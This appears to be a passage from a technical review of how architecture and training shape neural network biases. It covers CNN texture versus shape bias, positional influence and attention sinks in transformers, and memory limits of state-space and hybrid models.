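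Correlations with the fitted readout were low. In the first dataset, local brightness and contrast values predicted the voxels with a correlation of up to 0.111, while the best trained network reached 0.088. Because these simple measurements did better than every network in the comparison, a network's score at V1 is weak evidence that its architecture picks out the features a brain uses.

These results undermine the claim that training makes CNNs less like V1. Leutenegger did not test Kazemian and colleagues' comparison between untrained CNNs and other untrained designs, so the results don't refute it. The small CNN has only 32 channels in its first layer, so it provides little evidence about very wide networks.

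For later visual areas, training matters more. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures with recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex, using 62 pictures of objects. All nine predicted the responses well after training and after the researchers had fitted a weighted combination of each network's features to brain data. If very different designs predict brain responses about equally well after training, a good match is weak evidence of what any one design contributed.

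### Input directions that a ResNet fails to learn

Researchers can also measure what an untrained network is sensitive to without comparing it to a brain. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) did this in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, then checked whether those sensitivities predicted what the network could learn.

They began with the gradient of the network's output f with respect to its input x, which lists how steeply the output rises as each input number rises. Averaging over many random draws of the weights and inputs gives a matrix that they call the average geometry:

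G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

A direction u in the input space is a pattern of simultaneous changes, such as brightening the left half of an image and darkening the right half. The number uᵀGu is the average squared slope of the output along that direction. If this number is close to zero, untrained networks of this design hardly respond to the pattern.

The test task has two classes that form concentric circles. The circles lie in a plane within a space of many dimensions, and the remaining dimensions contain only random noise. If a and b are a point's coordinates within the plane, a² + b² determines its class. Rotating the plane leaves this rule the same but changes which inputs it depends on.

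A fully connected network with one wide enough hidden layer can learn the boundary at any orientation. ResNet18, a much larger CNN, seldom generalised when the orientation was random. It generalised when uᵀGu was large for both directions of the plane. When it was insensitive to one of them, it used noise in other dimensions to fit the training examples and failed on new ones.

An analysis of simple networks at the start of training suggests why. The change in a network's sensitivities depends on the variation in the data projected onto its existing sensitivities. If the network is barely sensitive to a direction at the start, it therefore gains almost no sensitivity to it, even if that direction separates the classes perfectly. Movahedi and colleagues hypothesise that this continues throughout training, and support the hypothesis with experiments on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, a collection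 of small photographs.

This is unusually direct evidence that an architecture can make a perfectly predictive feature very hard to learn. It doesn't establish a hard limit, because G is an average over random weights and some other setting of the weights might still solve the task. The practical effect may also be small, since a random direction in pixel space looks like television static, and such patterns rarely determine what a photograph shows.

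### Are CNNs biased towards texture?

With photographs, both texture and shape usually indicate the right answer, so researchers have to separate them artificially. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then calculated

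shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

CNNs mostly answered with the texture, whereas people mostly answered with the shape. The same study also trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random styles, which made texture an unreliable guide, and the network then favoured shape with no change to its architecture. Many readers nevertheless took the preference for texture as a built-in property of CNNs.

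*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, reports that architecture and training objective had small effects on texture bias. Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, had a much larger effect. One common augmentation is random cropping, and a small crop can cut off an object's outline while keeping plenty of its texture. With gentler cropping and added blur, noise and colour changes, networks classified images by shape rather than texture most of the time.

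In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected to the test. The texture in the hybrid pictures had an advantage because it included colours and bits of contour, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines. A forced choice also can't distinguish the feature that determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict from the features the network needs to recognise an ordinary picture.

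They therefore suppressed one feature at a time. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A smoothing filter reduces texture while keeping edges, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
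|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

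Burgert and colleagues reject the texture claim on this evidence and conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape. The improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% in the same ResNet-50 design supports their view that training can greatly reduce this reliance. The pieces of the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, slightly larger than a BagNet's patches. The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when these pieces were shuffled, so it probably doesn't work like a BagNet, although the artificial edges between the pieces may also have contributed to the drop.

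The comparison between texture and local shape is less even than it looks in the table. In the study's own validation, the texture filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network could depend equally on both and still lose more accuracy from the shuffling. The experiment shows that CNNs can do without much of the texture, but it isn't enough to rank the two features precisely.

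Other ways of separating shape from texture give different answers. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) smoothed away texture in one version of each picture and filled irregular cells with random pieces of the picture in another. ResNet101 recognised 32.6% of the smoothed pictures and 84.8% of the scrambled ones. They conclude that CNNs tend towards texture and that transformers are nearly balanced. But being a CNN clearly doesn't determine the bias by itself. ConvNeXt L, also a CNN, recognised 83.8% of the smoothed pictures and 96.9% of the scrambled ones, which their measure counts as a slight shape bias because it adjusts for how easy each version was for all the models.

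In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with the original score. A network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 80% and 20%. In a new test with clearer pictures, they ranked the correct label among all of a network's possible answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Because they chose classes that people find easy to recognise by shape or by texture, the neutral result may not hold for ordinary photographs.

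### What the choice of architecture still changes

The strongest evidence against a fixed preference comes from training the same architecture on different kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite pictures. It relied mainly on shape in the photographs. Colour mattered most in the medical images, and reliance on texture was strongest in the aerial and satellite pictures. The architecture allowed the network to use all three features, and the training data largely determined which ones it needed.

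Architecture still seems to influence how strongly a network depends on each feature, but to a lesser degree. Without local shape, EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy, while a ResNet-50 with fewer weights kept 61.8%. Developers trained these models differently, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tested a more specific change, dilation, which leaves gaps between the positions a filter covers. Dilation multiplies k − 1 in the receptive-field formula, so a filter with three weights per side and a dilation of 3 spans seven positions. They compared a standard ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version trained on ImageNet with dilated filters. A third version kept the standard network's filters and widened only the pooling windows. For each dataset, they trained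 only the final layer.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Wider filters, trained that way | Wider pooling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 75.1 | 69.2 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 45.0 | 58.7 |

Wider filters improved results on drawings and silhouettes, where outlines carry most of the information, but made them much worse on dog breeds, where fine details of the coat matter. This is roughly consistent with a larger window making broad shapes easier to use and small details harder. But the weights came from an earlier study, so other differences in training may have contributed.

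The results for wider pooling are harder to interpret. Sawada and colleagues describe them as a shift towards shape, but accuracy fell on four of the six datasets, including the sketches. The later filters were trained on the output of the original pooling, so some of the loss may simply come from unfamiliar input.

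## Attention and the position of information in a text

A transformer computes how much each token should draw on the others separately for each text, whereas a convolutional filter combines nearby pixels in the same proportions for every image. This mechanism, called attention, lets the last word of a long prompt use any earlier word. Yet language models have often retrieved a fact less reliably from the middle of a prompt than from its beginning or end, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Models may learn this pattern from their training text, or it may result from the way transformer layers connect, in which case it should already be present in a model with random weights.

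### Queries, keys and values

Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers, x. In the standard equations, which Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, set out before modifying them, the layer multiplies x by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

q = xW_Q, k = xW_K, v = xW_V

The score between token i and token j measures how well i's query matches j's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

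scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d

weightᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₘ exp(scoreᵢₘ)

Here d is the length of a key. The output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted this way. If a query scores 2, 0 and 1 against three keys, the weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. With values of 10, 20 and 30, the output is 15.8. If all three scores were 0, each weight would be one third and the output would be 20.

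Each layer runs many of these attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The next step processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between positions. A transformer keeps the key and value of every token, so its memory grows with the text, unlike designs with a fixed-size memory.

Nothing in these equations depends on word order. With attention alone, the representation of "bites" would be the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", whatever the weights. Designers therefore add a position encoding. The most common one, rotary position encoding or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, which makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens. Another, ALiBi, reduces the score by an amount that grows with distance.

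### The causal mask and residual connections

Most language models also have a causal mask, which gives every later token a weight of zero. During training, a model predicts the next token at all positions at once. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph* (2025) explains, the mask prevents it from using the tokens it has to predict.

If a prompt contains a document followed by a question, the mask prevents the model from using any information from the question when it computes its representations of the document. The model can combine the two only at the tokens that come after the document.

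A residual connection adds the output of attention to the layer's input instead of replacing it:

new x = x + attention(x)

The residual connections let each token's own content pass through many layers without mixing with anything else. This favours the last token, because the model uses its final representation to predict the next word. The mask instead favours early tokens, because they contribute to the averages of all later ones.

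### Four tokens and two layers

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) calculates the balance between these two effects in an untrained network. The calculation uses gradient influence, which is how much the network's output at the last position changes when the numbers representing an earlier token change slightly.

With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, and in a wide network all the attention scores are close to zero. Token i therefore gives weight 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. These attention weights form a matrix M, whose fourth row is ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼. A small change in a token barely alters the attention weights, so it affects other positions almost entirely through the values. The steps that process each token separately don't carry influence between positions.

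To include the residual connection, let a be the share of a layer's output that comes from attention. Each layer then acts as

N = (1 − a)I + aM

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. For a = 0.5 and four tokens, N is:

| Output at | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | From token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
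| Token 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |

Two layers multiply N by itself. Token 1 can reach the last position by way of any of the four tokens in the layer between, and its influence is the sum over these four routes:

(1/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 1/4) + (1/8 × 1/6) + (5/8 × 1/8) = 0.255

Token 4's only route is through itself, which gives 5/8 × 5/8 = 0.391. The next table adds the other tokens, the same network without residual connections (a = 1), and two deeper networks.

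| Layers | Attention share a | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.296 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.400 |

Without residual connections, influence falls steadily from the first token to the last. Adding them raises the last token's influence, so the low point moves to token 3, right before the end. Longer texts in this model show the same very lopsided U, with influence declining until the second-to-last token and then jumping at the last.

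The last two rows show that the U-shape also depends on how much each layer mixes. At 24 layers and a = 0.5, nearly all the influence comes from the first token. If attention contributes only 5% of each layer's output, the profile again looks much like the two-layer network's.

For long texts, Chowdhury derives a formula for influence at relative position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end. Without residual connections, a network with H layers has the density

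(ln 1/x)^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

In a deep network, the factorial makes this extremely small in the middle of the text, which Chowdhury calls a "dead zone". Residual connections greatly reduce the effect, because a token's influence can pass through attention in one layer and take the residual connection in all the others. The term for these routes, H × a × (1 − a)^(H−1), contains no factorial.

### What the untrained and trained networks showed

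Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, and the profiles with and without it also had a rank correlation of 0.99. The theory predicts this because random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves their scores just as random. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, had a similar profile.

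The rank correlation of 0.99 confirms the decline but hardly tests its size. It compares only the order of the positions, and the theory predicts a decline up to the second-to-last token for every value of a. The distance of 0.02 that Chowdhury also reports between the two curves is better evidence that the shape is right, because it measures how far influence would have to move along the text to turn one curve into the other.

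Chowdhury then measured the pretrained version of the same model on 200 texts. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence had risen from about 100 to about 1,000. Training had also spread the influence of the last token over the final 10–15% of the text and added sharp peaks where Chowdhury had joined excerpts from different documents. But the trough remained, and Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the bias.

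### Why trained models don't collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier predicted a more extreme effect in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They proved that in a causal transformer without residual connections, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. The proof covers both trained and random attention, provided the weights stay within fixed bounds. Softmax gives every allowed token a weight above zero, so each layer moves a little influence towards the start of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so influence that reaches it stays there.

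Position encodings can slow this down. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token of distance, Wu and colleagues find that influence after t layers peaks about t ÷ (eᵐ − 1) tokens back. For m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20. A penalty that strongly favours recent text in a single layer therefore favours it less as layers are added.

Real models with dozens of layers do not collapse this way. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the attention share. They estimated this share for each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, used the estimates to predict influence profiles, and compared the predictions with measured gradients. On their scale, 0 means the predicted and measured profiles are identical, and 1 means all the influence is at one end of the text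 in one profile and at the other end in the other.

| Assumed attention share | Average distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| 1 in every layer (no residual connections) | 0.62 |
| 0.5 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately for each layer | 0.09 |

As one would expect from the 24-layer example, adding residual connections hardly helps if the share is wrong. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that any fixed share above zero eventually leads to collapse. To avoid collapse in an infinitely deep network, the shares of all the layers must have a finite sum.

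Chowdhury objected to an earlier version of this work, arguing that coefficients taken from trained models cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. That is true of the shares. But for the models with ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalty. Their prediction for one of these models, MPT-30B, still came within 0.02 of the measured profile. For models with RoPE, they had to use averages of trained attention, so the objection is stronger for those models.

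Chowdhury shows that an untrained transformer has a position bias, though it differs slightly from the one seen in trained models. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the mask, the position encoding and the mixing shares account for most of the average profile after training, but training helped set those shares.

### Does training leave the bias in place?

Chowdhury's evidence about trained networks is weaker than the evidence about untrained ones. Qwen2-0.5B has only about half a billion parameters. Chowdhury also followed a new copy through its first 100 training steps and found that the trough persisted, but 100 steps on 50 documents is a tiny fraction of normal pretraining.

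Chowdhury's measure, the gradient of the sum of the model's scores for all possible next tokens, also has a problem. Adding the same number to every score changes the sum but not the predicted probabilities. This matters little in an untrained network, because every reasonable measure should have the same shape there. In a trained network, a token could affect the prediction strongly and the sum only slightly, or the reverse. Herasimchyk and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probability of the predicted token, and checked their results by blanking out tokens.

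Even a perfect measure of average influence would not show whether a model can find a fact in the middle of a text. The next word usually depends most on the words just before it, so a model that predicts ordinary text well should give recent words more influence. This may partly explain why the ratio rose during pretraining. When a model needs a fact from the middle to answer a question, attention can single it out. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a score 12.3 higher than all the others gives one token at least 99% of a head's weight, whatever its position. Chowdhury accepts that the bias is not insurmountable and that gradient influence does not directly measure retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the link to retrieval for future work.

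Results from retrieval tests are more encouraging. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions when the model did not use extended reasoning.

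| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle. Most of the newer models still do slightly better when it is at either end, but with 500 questions per position, a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, and some of that could be chance. Position affected accuracy even less in DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering.

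These results are hard to reconcile with a strong architectural barrier. In the theory, more layers deepen the trough, but larger models, which usually have more layers, mostly had smaller gaps. The test is limited, however, because twenty documents make a fairly short text by current standards and newer models than GPT-5.2 are now in use.

Li and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer through options A to D. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and by 20.8 in Chinese. Since the network was the same in both languages, its architecture alone can't explain the difference. The variation in Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy grew from 15.3 points to 56.9 when the prompt included five worked examples, which can themselves favour certain letters.

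Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks from scratch to find the match for an item among eight earlier ones. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more. This is good evidence that an architectural bias can survive training on balanced data. But the "lost in the middle" curve appeared only when the training data placed the answers at the beginning and the end. Placing them in other positions produced other curves. If natural text tends to put important information at both ends, pretraining could produce the "lost in the middle" curve in the same way, but Wu and colleagues did not establish whether it does.

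### Training on longer texts

Developers usually pretrain language models on fairly short texts, then on longer ones. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the second stage in Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters. They extended its context limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by changing its RoPE settings and training it on another 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

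Researchers tested retrieval by inserting a sentence about San Francisco into a long text, asking the model about it, and measuring how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model initially had the most trouble when the sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through. Further training reduced this disadvantage. Retrieval heads, which are attention heads that specialise in finding and copying earlier text, also became stronger and more numerous.

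Chowdhury expects overcoming the trough to require a training penalty aimed at it. Hunyuan improved without one when it was trained to predict the next token in long documents. The RoPE settings changed before this training began, so they can't account for the improvement during it.

The model's pass-or-fail score was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the right answer kept rising until about 150 billion. A perfect score on such a test therefore doesn't rule out a weakness in the middle of a text. The test also involves copying out a distinctive sentence, which is easier than combining several facts. Hunyuan's score on question answering over long texts, which is closer to ordinary use, rose from 68.7 to 79.4 over the first 100 billion tokens.

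### Attention sinks

Training can also create a position preference that was not there at the start. In many trained models, heads put much of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink, even when it carries no useful information. In a standard model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average. With the equal attention weights of an untrained network, it would receive about 0.2% in a text of 4,096 tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that sinks appear during pretraining, once a model has trained effectively on enough data.

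Attention sinks may arise because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token can absorb it because the causal mask leaves that token available to every later one, and its value can be small enough to add almost nothing to the output. A sink can therefore receive half of a head's attention with little effect on the answer.

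Experiments with other ways of calculating attention weights support this account. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) uses a task in which a model must respond to a trigger token and do nothing at other positions. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can do this well only by forming a sink. A model whose attention weights could all be zero solved the task without one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters when their attention weights did not have to add up to 1.

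*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists several other explanations, including some based on unusually large activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 the sink appears at exactly the layer where the numbers representing the first token suddenly become very large. But large activations do not seem to be essential to the sink. When Qiu and colleagues changed how their model computed values, the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention.

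Chowdhury argues that the geometry of the causal mask is the true origin of attention sinks. The mask probably explains where sinks form better than why they form. Wu and colleagues found that if the mask makes the first several tokens available to all positions, sinks appear on all of those tokens. But in Chowdhury's derivation, every layer spreads its attention evenly, and early tokens gain influence only because many layers are stacked. A sink is a large attention weight within a single layer, and a network has to learn it.

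### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues found a small change to the architecture that makes sinks largely unnecessary. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token:

new output = output × σ(xW)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W is an additional weight matrix. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of attending to the first token. With gates, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

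To see whether this helps with long texts, they trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and then stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 without further training. These are the scores on RULER, a set of long-text tasks:

| | Standard attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before stretching | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 32,000 tokens, after stretching | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 128,000 tokens, after stretching | 31.65 | 58.82 |

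Removing most of the attention sink made almost no difference within the training length, so sinks probably did little harm there. Gated models had an advantage only when the context was extended beyond that length. Qiu and colleagues suspect that standard models rely on sinks to balance their attention, and that changing the position encoding to extend the context upsets this balance. They reported scores by text length but not by the position of the relevant information, so it remains unknown whether gates also make the middle of a text easier to use.

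## Fixed and growing memory

A transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, and so does the computation needed to search it. Recurrent networks and the related, more recent state-space models compress everything they have processed into a fixed-size set of numbers called the state. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but a long text can contain more information than the state can hold.

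### One update of each

When a transformer processes a new token, each attention head adds one key and one value to its store and leaves the existing entries unchanged.

A state-space layer overwrites its state instead. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the update for Mamba, a leading design of this kind:

new state = e^(ΔA) × old state + ΔB × x

output = C × new state

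Here x is the current token's representation. The layer computes B, C and the gate Δ from x, so different tokens can change the state by different amounts. Suppose the state is a single number, 10, the input is 4, A is −1 and B is 1:

| Gate Δ | Share of old state kept | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 9.05 + 0.40 = 9.45 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.50 + 12.00 = 12.50 |

A small gate mostly preserves the old state, and a large one mostly replaces it. In both cases the 10 is no longer stored, and many other pairs of old state and input would also have given 9.45. Real layers hold far more numbers, about a million per layer in the larger of the two Mamba models that Yarden and colleagues tested.

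In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the memory that one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs for a text of 32,768 tokens. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Type of layer | 32,768 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 512 MiB | 1,024 MiB |
| Full attention with shared keys and values | 128 MiB | 256 MiB |
| Attention to the last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB | 16 MiB |
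| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 1.05 MiB | 1.05 MiB |

### Counting bits

Suppose a model has to process n random tokens from a vocabulary of V and then repeat them. There are Vⁿ possible texts. A state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ different values, and once the text is over, everything the model writes depends on that value. The model can therefore reproduce at most 2ᵇ texts, so copying all of them requires

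b ≥ n × log₂(V)

A three-bit state, for example, has eight values. There are 16 four-letter strings of a and b, so the model must get at least half of them wrong. With five letters, it must get at least three quarters wrong.

A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits to store, so a 16 KiB state (131,072 bits) can hold at most about 8,400 of them. Beyond that, each additional token reduces the maximum share of texts that the model can copy by a factor of 50,000. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved the general bound in *Repeat After Me* (2024). It doesn't depend on the number of weights or the amount of computation per token, so no training can get around it.

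The bound applies to any model whose memory stays the same size, including older recurrent networks and transformers in which every layer attends only to recent tokens. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) also includes Titans, a design whose memory is a small network that keeps learning while the model is in use. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that such arguments assume numbers have limited precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could store any amount of text. Computers typically use 16 or 32 bits per number, so the assumption holds in practice.

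The limit is often high, though. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, and if a model could compress it to 4 bits per token, 16 KiB would hold about 32,800 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet layer in the table has enough bits for about 567,000 random tokens. The counting argument can't explain cases where a model with a state that large forgets something from a few pages earlier.

### Copying strings and looking up phone numbers

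Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn the task. In another test, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, but one with a position encoding designed for the task stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

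They then gave pretrained models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both families were trained on the same text, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting it. Shuffling the words of a passage made both worse at copying it, but the effect was much larger for Mamba, as one would expect if its state depended on compressing the text.

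These results are in line with the bound but don't demonstrate it, because, as Jelassi and colleagues note, the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages they failed to copy. In the terms used for the fruit sorter, the experiments found a default preference well inside the hard limit. Exact copying is easy to learn with attention but difficult with a recurrent update, even where it is possible.

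### Tracking a coin under five cups

A network can also fail when it has very little to remember. Suppose a coin is under the first of five cups. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5 moves the coin to cup 2. The same swaps in reverse order move it to cup 3. Five different objects have only 120 possible arrangements, which fit into seven bits, but the model has to apply the swaps in the right order.

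Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that Mamba and an earlier design called S4 cannot do this for sequences of any length with a fixed number of layers, given one assumption. Earlier work had found the same limit for transformers. The proof compares networks with circuits:

- Everything these networks can compute belongs to a class called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the circuits may get wider.
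- Combining swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may also get deeper as the input gets longer.
- If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no network confined to TC⁰ can solve the swap problem.

The proof assumes that the two classes differ, which is a widely held but unproved conjecture. If the conjecture were false, this limit would disappear, whereas the copying bound doesn't depend on any conjecture. The proof also doesn't rule out success on short sequences, because a network with enough layers can handle any given length.

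Following swaps is hard for Mamba, even though it updates its state one token at a time, because each update multiplies every number in the state by a factor of its own. It can fade the number that stands for cup 1, but it can't move that number into the place of cup 3. An older kind of recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function at every update, can do this with one layer, but its updates are hard to run in parallel, so it is slow to train on long texts.

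Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained networks on a closely related problem. A single-layer recurrent network handled every length they tried, but transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Those three architectures also needed more layers on a control problem that TC⁰ circuits can solve, so some of the difficulty may lie in learning a solution, even where one exists.

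### Recurrent designs that can swap

The way out is an update that can mix the numbers in the state, in a manner that depends on the current token. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal built one such variant of S4, and it learned the problem with a single layer. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in several recent language models, can do something similar after a small change. Apart from a decay factor, it multiplies the old state by

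I − βkkᵀ

where k is a key of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Take k = (1, −1)/√2, β close to 1 and a state that holds the numbers 7 and 3. The multiplication turns them into 5 and 5, which loses track of which was which. If the designer replaces β with 2β, the same key turns 7 and 3 into 3 and 7, which is a swap.

Merrill, Li and colleagues tested the difference on short programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables. A purely recurrent network with the doubled β was almost perfectly accurate at every length tested, but without it, accuracy after 128 updates was 22%, about what guessing among five values would give. Their own model uses the doubled β, but Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, two other recent models with Gated DeltaNet layers, do not.

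### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers, so they have both a fixed state and a growing store. *Olmo Hybrid* proves that a hybrid can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In this problem, a program stores a long list of bits and swaps five variables that point to places in the list, and the model must then give the bit that one of the variables points to. The recurrent layers can track the swaps, and attention can look up the bit. In tests, the hybrid was essentially perfect, while the pure transformer and pure recurrent network got worse as the programs got longer.

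The same study trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer and compared it with Olmo 3, a very similar transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On the long-text tasks of RULER, Olmo 3 scored higher at 4,000 tokens (95.8 against 92.8), but the hybrid did at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). The hybrid's score at 64,000 rose to 85.0 when the team removed the model's rotary position encoding before the final training on long texts.

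This is good evidence for hybrids, but not for replacing full attention with recurrence. The hybrid replaced the three quarters of Olmo 3's layers that attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Both models kept full attention in the remaining quarter, so the experiment mainly compared two kinds of fixed memory. *Retrievit* (2026) compared small models on artificial retrieval tasks, with more mixed results. Hybrids beat pure state-space models and sometimes transformers, but transformers still did best when the answer required linking two associations.

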